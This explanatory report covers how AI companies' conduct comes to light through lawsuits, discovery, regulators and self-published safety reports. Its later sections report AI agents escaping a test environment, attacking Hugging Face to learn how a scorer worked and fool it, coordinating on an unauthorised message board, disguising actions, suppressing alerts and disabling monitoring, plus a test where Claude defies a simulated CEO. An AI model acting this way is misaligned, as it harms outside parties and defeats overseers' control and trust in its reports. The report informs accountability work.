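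Altman's denial contradicts the board's 2023 statement, but it rests mainly on his own account of what he intended. A text or an email can show that he told two people different things, but it can't easily establish whether he meant to mislead them or had changed his mind in between. Sutskever gave such a case as his example of a lie, testifying that Altman had told him and a colleague, Jakub, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

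The documents helped Altman more in his dispute with Musk. Altman testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI, and even wanted it to pass to his children after his death. The part about the children is Altman's recollection. But in private notes from September 2017, long before the lawsuit, Brockman described the negotiations as "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and complained that accepting Musk's terms would destroy the other founders' ability to choose.

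### Brockman's journal

Those notes, which Musk's side called a diary, were probably the documents most damaging to OpenAI in the case. In September 2017 Musk told his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying with it as a nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent word that he would like to continue with it.

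In November, Brockman wrote privately that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A B-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose.) He also wrote that it would be wrong, and "pretty morally bankrupt", to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. Days later, he wrote that it would be nice to be "making the billions".

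Brockman's journal contradicts the assurances Musk received. It is much better evidence of what Brockman was thinking at the time than his memory nine years later. Gonzalez Rogers wrote in January that the notes "could be read to suggest" an intent to deceive, and left the question for trial.

Brockman's notes can also be read more kindly, as those of someone who was undecided and had scruples. OpenAI did not create its for-profit arm until 2019, more than a year after Musk had left the board. Brockman testified that he had meant that a conversion would serve OpenAI's mission, but that it would be hard to look at yourself in the mirror, according to *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company’s For-Profit Pivot*.

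In his 2017 notes, Brockman also asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He testified that his stake was now worth almost $30 billion, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported. That is about 3.5% of OpenAI at its valuation at the time, $852 billion. The figure did not contradict any number that OpenAI had published, but it is in tension with the company's founding promise that it would not be "organized for the private gain of any person".

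Emails in the case also showed that Brockman's initial pay at OpenAI was a $10 million stake in Altman's family office, the firm that manages Altman's personal wealth. Musk learned of this only when he asked in 2017, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. The stake tied Brockman financially to Altman, which others at OpenAI might have wanted to know.

Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, raised the same question about donors in an email to colleagues. Altman had told Microsoft in 2018 about plans for a commercial venture, and Scott wrote, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?"

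### Musk under questioning

Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original mission and asked the judge to exclude evidence about xAI's business. She mostly refused. xAI was a for-profit rival that Musk had launched in 2023, and it had bid for OpenAI's assets in February 2025, so she considered it "highly relevant" to his credibility and financial incentives. She barred detailed argument about xAI's corporate documents but declined to exclude the deposition testimony and 14 exhibits in dispute.

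Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Rosie Campbell, a former employee who testified about the company's safety record, agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI, TechCrunch reported. She called this her "speculative opinion", and outsiders can learn almost nothing from it about either company's testing. But it does weaken the idea that Musk sued because he cared more about safety.

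Other records complicate Musk's claim to have opposed commercialisation from the start. In the 2017 talks he proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow", but insisted that OpenAI remain a philanthropic project.

Musk's most damaging answers were about when he became suspicious. He said in his deposition that he had started to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled". In August 2018, Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit arm, but Musk testified that he "did not read the fine print", according to the courtroom notes of Lopatto and Robertson (2026). He said he had believed a later email in which Altman claimed that investors "should never expect a profit". In September 2020, he complained publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Each of these points helped OpenAI argue that he had known enough to sue years earlier.

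### A verdict about dates

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jury was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers made the binding decision. She adopted the jury's finding the same day and dismissed the claims.

Depending on the claim, Musk had two or three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, about the conduct he complained about. He filed in August 2024, so a three-year claim was too late if he knew or should have known before August 2021. Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he discovered the full extent of the change only in 2023, when Microsoft announced a $10 billion investment. In January the judge had considered this plausible enough for a trial.

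According to The Decoder (2026), the jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form. Nobody decided whether Altman and Brockman had made Musk a promise or broken it. The dispute over Altman's candour with his board was even further from what the jurors had to decide. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said afterwards that there was overwhelming evidence that the suit was an "after-the-fact contrivance by a competitor", but the jury made no such finding. In Bovens's terms, OpenAI's leaders had to explain themselves and answer questions, but the forum never passed judgement on their conduct.

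Musk said he would appeal, calling the result a "calendar technicality", but his chances look poor. Al Jazeera's *Elon Musk loses US lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Gonzalez Rogers said in court that Musk might face an uphill battle because the timing was a question of fact. Appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor, made a similar point in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*. A win on appeal would probably lead to more proceedings in the trial court, not a ruling that Musk had been right about OpenAI.

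### Questions nobody had a reason to ask

The trial took place because Musk, a very rich competitor of OpenAI, sued, and the lawyers asked about whatever might help them win. Musk's side needed to show broken promises and dishonesty, while OpenAI's side needed to show that Musk had known about its plans and wanted control. Neither side needed a full account of how OpenAI tests its models. Even Musk's expert on AI safety, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gave opinions on the technology's risks and the industry's incentives but not on OpenAI's safety practices.

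Lawyers can also miss evidence. Sutskever had written a second memo, criticising Brockman, and confirmed in his deposition that his lawyers had a copy. Molo complained that they had not handed it over, and Sutskever's lawyer replied that Musk's team had known about it and had never asked for it. A regulator or an auditor investigating OpenAI's leadership would presumably have wanted both memos.

Memory also limits testimony. Sutskever could give the substance of his memo with the pages in front of him, but without documents he often could not remember who had asked for it, what they had said or how he had reacted. Witnesses also tend to remember what reflects well on them. This is a serious weakness in a case that depends so much on who was telling the truth. Two weeks into the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) still reported no "smoking-gun document".

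But no other channel had produced this evidence. A securities filing would be unlikely to mention that a chief executive may have misled a colleague about a safety review, because one such conversation is seldom material to investors. System cards and outside evaluations cover the model, not executives' messages. Journalists had published parts of the story, but mostly from sources who could not be named or questioned. The trial identified the accusers and let OpenAI's lawyers challenge their claims. Cross-examination showed that parts of Sutskever's memo were second-hand, which made it weaker evidence than it would otherwise have seemed.

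Gonzalez Rogers said after the verdict that the trial had been worth holding "to bring clarity", according to *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The trial clarified a good deal about events from 2017 to 2023, but the safety-board episode was already two and a half years old when the jurors heard about it, and OpenAI had released many models since. The court had also deferred Musk's competition and false-advertising claims, along with OpenAI's counterclaims, to a second phase, so the jurors heard little evidence on those subjects. When TechCrunch asked OpenAI during the trial about its current approach to aligning highly capable AI, the company declined to comment.

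## Internal documents obtained by plaintiffs and governments

Employees' emails and memos often show what a company knew and when, and a court can force the company to hand them over. Greg Brockman's journal reached the public this way in Musk's lawsuit. Authors, bereaved parents and rival companies have used the same procedure against AI developers, and governments can demand documents without suing first.

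### From request to public record

In a US federal case, each side sends the other written requests for documents and normally gets a response within 30 days. A request must be relevant to a claim or defence, and it must be proportional. To judge proportionality, the court considers the likely value of the documents, the cost of finding them, the money at stake and which side already has the information. An author suing over copyright can probably get emails about how a company acquired its books, but not all of its engineers' emails. The lawyers usually negotiate whose files to search and which search terms to use.

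A company can withhold confidential legal advice, but it has to list what it is withholding. If it refuses a request for documents without good reason, the other side can ask the judge to order it to comply. A judge who finds that a company deliberately destroyed electronic files can tell the jury to assume the files would have hurt the company's case.

A protective order determines who may read the documents. Outside lawyers and approved experts can read a document labeled "attorneys' eyes only", but the client usually can't, so a novelist suing an AI company may never see the memos her lawyers obtained. Companies often require experts to inspect source code and training data on a supervised computer with no internet connection.

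Like depositions, documents become public through court filings or at trial. The company can ask the judge to seal a filing, and its opponents or journalists can ask the judge to unseal it. In California's federal courts, a company needs "compelling reasons" to seal evidence about the merits of a case, and embarrassment is not enough. The standard is lower for documents attached to procedural disputes.

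A settlement usually ends the release of internal documents, because there is no trial and protective orders typically require both sides to return or destroy confidential documents. The settlement terms can also be secret. Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple* describes a settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, over the deal that put ChatGPT on the iPhone. SpaceXAI was still pursuing OpenAI over the same deal, but OpenAI had to file an emergency motion to find out what the other two had agreed.

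### Training data in the copyright cases

Much of what outsiders know about where leading developers got books for training comes from lawsuits. The main legal question in these cases is whether training a model on a book is "fair use", which US law allows without the copyright owner's permission.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the novelist Richard Kadrey, the comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors sued Meta in 2023 over its Llama models. Meta had said that Llama 3's training data came from "publicly available sources". Messages unsealed in January 2025 showed that Meta had used Library Genesis (LibGen), a large online collection of pirated books. An engineer had written that torrenting (downloading through a file-sharing network) from a company laptop "doesn't feel right". According to an internal memo, Meta's AI team got approval to use LibGen after an "escalation to MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg,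 the chief executive.

Meta had asked to keep much of this material secret, but Judge Vince Chhabria refused, writing that the request was designed to "avoid negative publicity" rather than to protect business information from competitors. The training datasets stayed under the protective order, so the public still has no full list of what Llama was trained on.

The authors lost their main claim despite these revelations. In June 2025 Chhabria ruled that Meta's training was fair use, largely because the authors had not presented enough evidence that Llama harmed the market for their books. He let a separate claim about sharing pirated files continue.

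Judge William Alsup's ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* the same month revealed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022. The company later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Alsup considered the training and the scanning fair use, but he did not accept that defence for the library of pirated copies.

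This meant a jury could in theory have awarded more than $72 billion against Anthropic, because US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work and the case covered about 482,000 works. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,100 a work before legal fees, and to destroy the pirated files.

The settlement cancelled a trial planned for December, at which Anthropic's founders would probably have had to explain the downloads in public. Authors could still search a list of the works covered, and in January 2026 the court unsealed a planning document about the scanning, which Anthropic called Project Panama. Anthropic's staff had written in the document, "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this."

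Outsiders still can't tell which books went into which model. When Anthropic settled, it said it had not used pirated books to build any model it released, but outsiders have no training records to check this against.

*The New York Times v. OpenAI* led to a long dispute over ChatGPT users' conversations. The newspaper sued in December 2023, alleging that ChatGPT could reproduce its articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the chatbot and that such copying was rare in normal use, which users' chats could help confirm or refute.

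In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted, including many that users had deleted. That duty ended in September. In November she ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026.

OpenAI had objected that more than 99.99% of those chats had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. But the rest are useful too, because working out how often ChatGPT copies articles requires also counting the chats in which it doesn't. Only the lawyers and their experts can examine the sample, not the newspaper's reporters.

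The public learned more from authors' suits against OpenAI. The courts combined these suits with the newspaper's case for pretrial work. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI listed two book collections, Books1 and Books2, without saying where they came from. Court filings showed that OpenAI had built them from LibGen and deleted them in 2022. OpenAI first told the court that it had deleted them because it no longer used them, then argued that attorney-client privilege covered its reasons.

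### Allegations and evidence after a teenager's death

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. A complaint contains accusations that the plaintiff has not yet had to prove, and outsiders can check some of the accusations in *Raine v. OpenAI* much better than others.

The best evidence came from the family rather than from discovery. Adam's father found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his son's phone, and the complaint quotes many of them. The extracts are direct evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but the family's lawyers chose them. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and it gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. Readers without those transcripts could not judge whether the extracts were typical.

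The Raines had weaker support for their claims about decisions inside OpenAI. They alleged that the company squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into one week so that it could launch before Google announced a rival product. A newspaper had already reported in 2024, relying partly on unnamed employees, that OpenAI rushed the tests. The family could use discovery to get the testing schedule and staff messages from that spring, which would be much better evidence.

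Florida's June lawsuit makes a similar accusation, which the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* describes as "suppressing internal safety warnings". PPC Land (2026) reports that the complaint is more than 80 pages long and has ten counts. A second complaint adds evidence only if it contains new documents or witnesses.

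In October 2025 the Raines added an allegation that OpenAI had weakened its rules on suicide before Adam's death, telling its models to continue conversations about suicide instead of refusing. This claim was easier to check because OpenAI had published versions of the rules, so anyone could compare the wording. Internal documents would be needed to find out why the company changed them and whether any staff objected.

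The lawsuit seems to have had an effect before it produced any internal documents. Within a month of the family's suit, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman and by steps OpenAI had taken since then, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

### Apple's request for OpenAI's files

Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how a judge decides what a company must hand over. Apple sued in July 2026, alleging that former employees had taken its trade secrets to OpenAI, which is developing a consumer device. Apple asked to receive some evidence sooner than usual. Judge Edward Davila granted part of the request on 13 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). Two weeks later he gave Apple access to more evidence,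 according to InternetUA's *Apple отримала доступ до нових доказів у справі проти OpenAI* (2026).

| What Apple wanted | Ruling on 13 October | Ruling on 27 October |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of devices that the defendants had already collected | Granted | |
| Guides and scripts for interviewing Apple staff who applied to OpenAI's hardware group | Granted | |
| Depositions of four people | Granted for three, refused for the fourth for now | |
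| All research documents on metal finishes, power management and batteries for consumer devices | Refused on the fast schedule | Testimony from company representatives allowed |
| Records involving "Apple Originated Information" | Postponed because the term was too vague | More material allowed after the parties agreed on a narrower definition |

Davila called Apple's fear that logs and other digital traces would disappear "well-taken", as Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* also reports. But he found the defendants' argument that Apple wanted to "rummage" through a competitor's files "not entirely frivolous". Apple's narrow requests therefore did better than its broad ones. The later ruling let Apple ask which AI tools one former employee had used, including ChatGPT and Claude, because he might have put confidential files into them.

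OpenAI has made a nearly identical accusation against Apple. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reports OpenAI's claim that a former employee took files about an unreleased AI product to Apple. Both companies now have a reason to keep evidence sealed, so the public may see little of it before the trial. AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026) puts the trial more than seven months away.

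### What governments can compel

Governments can ask about matters that no private plaintiff has a reason to raise. The table compares three bodies that have questioned AI companies.

| Body | What it can demand | Penalty for refusing or answering falsely | What the public usually sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state attorney general | Documents, written answers and testimony, by subpoena, even before a lawsuit | A court can order the company to comply and punish it for contempt; lying under oath is perjury | Little, unless the state sues or publishes its findings |
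| US congressional committee | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Up to a year in prison for refusing; up to five years for knowingly lying | Most hearings, and any documents the committee releases |
| European Commission | Information from developers of general-purpose AI models, and access to the models | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Little until the Commission announces a decision |

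The Commission's powers come from the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request for information must state its purpose, its deadline and the possible fines. A company is responsible for misleading answers sent by its lawyers. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can also appoint independent experts to test a model and can request access to its source code. In extreme cases, it can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market.

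A false answer to the European Commission is easier to punish than a false answer to Congress. US prosecutors must prove that a witness lied knowingly, whereas Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission fine companies for negligence, including for incomplete answers. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) says fines for bad answers are capped at 1% of turnover, but the law sets the same 3% cap as for other violations. The paper is more persuasive when it argues that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has too few staff. It cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising AI models by 2030.

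### Altman's answer to a senator

AI executives have usually testified to Congress voluntarily. On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman testified under oath before a Senate subcommittee. When Senator John Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money, Altman replied, "I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI."

Outsiders could later check both parts of Altman's claim, about his pay and his equity. The 2023 tax return of OpenAI's nonprofit listed his pay as about $76,000, which is more than health insurance costs but very little for the head of such a company. OpenAI stated on its website that Altman held no equity directly but had an indirect interest through a fund run by his old firm, Y Combinator. The fund had made a small investment in OpenAI. In December 2024, Altman described this interest as a "tiny sliver".

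Altman's answer was therefore accurate about shares in his own name but incomplete about his financial interests, which Kennedy was asking about. The amount was apparently too small to have influenced him much. But a follow-up question would have brought out the rest, as with Samuel Bronston's answer about Swiss bank accounts, and Kennedy instead joked that Altman needed a lawyer or an agent.

Committees can also question people who have seen inside several companies. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) mentions testimony to Congress from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR said that many leading developers mainly use other AI systems to watch models during tests, or rely on written instructions to restrain them. A legislator could use this testimony to ask each company how many people watch its tests.

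### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its safety practices. Most of the case concerns events in July, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped.

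According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

The larger figure is still the state's account of what OpenAI said. It is probably accurate, because OpenAI could easily expose an invented figure. Its meaning is less certain, because some of the incidents may have been trivial and the state and the company may define losing control differently.

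Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. The state complains that the company has answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. California also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which is hard to assess because the state says OpenAI has refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents. The state may have other sources, such as former employees, or it may be relying on discovery to prove the claim later.

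OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with Attorney General Bonta. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes the company's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, as saying that the state was singling OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Pusateri also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since July. Some of the state's case comes from such publications. According to Boone, Bonta cited OpenAI's own report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

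The financial penalty depends on how a court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. Counting only 80 incidents would bring the total to $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts can count individual deceptive communications instead. In 2022, an appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of medical implants. The state also wants OpenAI to give up related profits and is asking a judge to order changes to its testing, which could matter more than the fines.

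### The European Commission's questions

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the developers.

OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily gave the AI Office documents after the summer's incidents, in which Anthropic's models also got into three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the AI Office considered these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said the requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.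 One question was whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

The next step would be formal investigations. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that these could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had received replies from both companies and was assessing them.

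It is unclear whether the AI Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during internal tests. Some lawyers think the exemption applies. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the lawyers are right, the Commission would have much less power over testing, which is when these models caused damage.

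The size of any fine could also depend heavily on timing, because the limit is based on revenue in the previous financial year. In 2026, Anthropic could be fined at most about $138 million, which is 3% of its 2025 revenue. In 2027, the limit would be at least $1 billion, because Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone.

### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Discovery can expose people who have nothing to do with a case. In the newspaper's lawsuit, the court made OpenAI keep chats that ChatGPT users thought they had deleted. Removing names helps, but people tell chatbots about their jobs, illnesses and families, and such details can identify them. OpenAI also had a selfish reason to raise privacy concerns, since the chats might hurt its defence.

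Plaintiffs lose privacy too. In the Raine case, OpenAI's lawyers asked the family for a list of people who had attended Adam's memorial. Lawyers can argue that such requests help them find witnesses, but the requests may also discourage other families from suing.

Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets. A competitor could save a lot of money by learning how OpenAI selects and filters its training data. But companies also have an incentive to label embarrassing documents as trade secrets. Judges cannot check every label in a case with millions of pages, and the other side's lawyers usually challenge only the labels that interfere with their case. So documents that would interest the public can stay secret because nobody in the case needed to challenge their labels.

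Discovery is also expensive. The New York Times Company reported spending $10.8 million on its generative AI litigation in 2024, before the fight over chat logs began. Few writers could afford that, but those who sued Anthropic could bring a case because their lawyers expected a share of the damages, which copyright law sets at a minimum of $750 for most infringed works. Someone who only wants to know whether a company ran the safety tests it promised has no damages to share with a lawyer and usually no right to sue.

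## What companies publish about their models, and who can check it

AI companies publish a lot about their models, and anyone can read it. Anthropic, for example, publishes a system card with each model release and a risk report every three to six months. It has also begun to publish more separate reports on how its models behave, such as *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). But the company that writes these documents also ran most of the tests.

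### How companies produce these documents

Before releasing a model, a company decides which abilities and dangers to test for. It builds or buys the tests and runs them, often on versions of the model that outsiders can't use. Its staff write up the results, and the company decides what to publish and when. Some laws now require parts of this, but the company still makes most of the choices. If it leaves out a test that went badly, readers will probably never know the test existed.

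Research papers have a similar weakness. A company's researchers can post a paper online without peer review, and their employer can stop them from posting it at all.

The company also designs the situations in which it tests a model. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers showed Claude evidence that a new Anthropic model had failed a safety test. A simulated Dario Amodei told Claude to drop the matter, but Claude kept raising the alarm and helped an employee blow the whistle. Readers may see this behavior as principled or disobedient. The Bureau questioned what such an artificial scenario can prove, given the company's incentives. The lead researcher replied that the findings still exposed serious gaps in control and accountability.

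In a risk report, an AI company makes an argument about whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. In Anthropic's pilot report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk from models acting on their own was "very low, but not fully negligible". A later report covered Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to certain customers. Anthropic did not believe the model had dangerous goals of its own, but had seen it misbehave to complete tasks.

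The public versions of these reports are incomplete. Anthropic removes text it thinks would help people misuse its models, or that is commercially sensitive and not useful enough to the public to justify publishing. One entry in the contents list of its February 2026 report reads only "[Appendix redacted]". The company shows the missing text to some outside reviewers and to an internal team that looks for flaws in its arguments, and asks both whether the redactions are appropriate. This is better than asking readers to trust the company alone, but readers still have to trust the reviewers.

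### Reading, repeating and looking inside

Outsiders can check a published result in three ways. The easiest is to read the method. A careful reader can see what the company counted as success and whether its conclusion follows from its numbers. Reading the method can expose a weak argument, but not an invented number or a missing test.

Repeating the test is a stronger check, but outsiders can do it only if the company publishes details such as the code and scoring rules. Even then, their results may not be comparable. For example, Anthropic runs its hacking tests without the safeguards built into its released models, so a customer who copied a test exactly would be testing a different system. Companies also have good reason to keep some tests secret, such as detailed questions about biological weapons.

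The strongest check is to see internal evidence, which requires the company's permission or a legal order. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report, it saw an unredacted draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. METR asked Anthropic to confirm in writing the assumptions its review depended on, but could not publish the answers.

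METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and mostly agreed with it, but doubted that the company's alignment tests were sensitive enough. A model may behave better when it realises it is being tested. METR also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried to measure how much companies publish about their foundation models, the large models on which many products run. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its test results, and 36 cover its use after release. A company earns a point for each indicator on which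 it discloses enough detail.

The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports on their main model, down from 14 the year before. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers searched public documents, with help from an AI agent, for six important companies that did not submit reports, including Anthropic and xAI.

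Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) brings all 13 reports together, so outsiders can check how the companies were scored. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then challenge their scores or add information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The average score was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

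| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | | 64 | 95 | The company |
| Writer | | 56 | 72 | The company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | The company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | The researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | The company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | The company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | The company |
| DeepSeek | | | 32 | The researchers |
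| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | The company |
| Alibaba | | | 26 | The researchers |
| Mistral | | 55 | 18 | The researchers |
| Midjourney | | | 14 | The researchers |
| xAI | | | 14 | The researchers |

A high score means a company disclosed a lot, but the researchers did not audit whether its answers were true. Companies that cooperated by writing their own reports averaged 54, while the others averaged 25, partly because a company filling in the form can reveal things it had never published.

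Companies were most secretive about training data. They earned 15% of the available points for its basic properties, such as its size and the languages it contains, and eight of the 13 companies earned none. Only IBM named the sources of the data it had licensed, although journalists have reported many licensing deals. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for what goes into a model.

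Nine companies disclosed who provided their computing power, but only IBM and Writer disclosed how much they had used. Only those two also disclosed what their model had cost to build, which IBM put at about $10 million and Writer at $7 million to $8 million. The companies thought to use the most computing power were the most secretive about it.

Twelve companies published the results of capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Only four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. IBM was the only one whose risk tests outsiders could repeat, and no company made its tests of safeguards repeatable.

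No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions it used to test the model. Without that information, a score can hide how well the model answers new questions. Suppose a model scores 90% on a 100-question test. If it had memorised the answers to 40 of the questions from its training data, it got 50 of the 60 new ones right, or 83%. If it had memorised 80, it got only 10 of the 20 new ones right, or 50%.

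Anthropic gave the same explanation for 27 of the 100 indicators, that the information was proprietary. Google gave more specific reasons. For example, it argued that disclosing how much computing power it had used, combined with other details, could help competitors or attackers reverse-engineer its models.

Wan and colleagues think the wide range of scores shows that secrecy is largely a choice. IBM's score of 95 partly supports this, but a model that cost $10 million probably contains fewer valuable secrets than one of OpenAI's or Google's, so IBM had less to lose by being open.

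### Has transparency really fallen?

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presented the new index as evidence that the industry was withholding key information. Companies do seem to have become less transparent, but the fall in score from 58 to 40.69 exaggerates how much they changed.

One reason is that the researchers rewrote most of the index. Nine indicators stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones, and 55 were new. Some became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for.

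The researchers also scored a different group of companies in 2025. The nine companies in both editions averaged 55.3 in 2024 and 49.2 in 2025, a fall of about six points, compared with 17 for the overall average. Most of the overall fall therefore came from the change in which companies were scored, as the new group included low scorers such as xAI. The indicators also became stricter, so even the six-point fall may not show that companies became more secretive.

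Individual answers are better evidence. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

The 2025 index is out of date because it covers the main models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3. Wan and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2026, but there appears to be no 2026 edition of the index yet.

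### What METR saw at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders examine far more evidence than a system card contains after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found during six days at OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its GPT-5.6 Sol model to analyse the data, and they used about $400,000 worth.

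The investigators spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They also received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the agents' unedited written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were taking a hacking test in which many of the tasks were impossible. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but took part anyway.

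The agents also tampered with the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had successfully disguised. The investigators found only small experiments in tampering, but they could not rule out having missed more sophisticated attempts.

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days, then twice asked them back to deal with gaps in the data. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the break-in. On the third, OpenAI added a larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators traced 100 random messages to their senders. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Readers of a system card cannot run a similar check because they don't know what the company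 left out.

The investigators couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, and they had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves. The material was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

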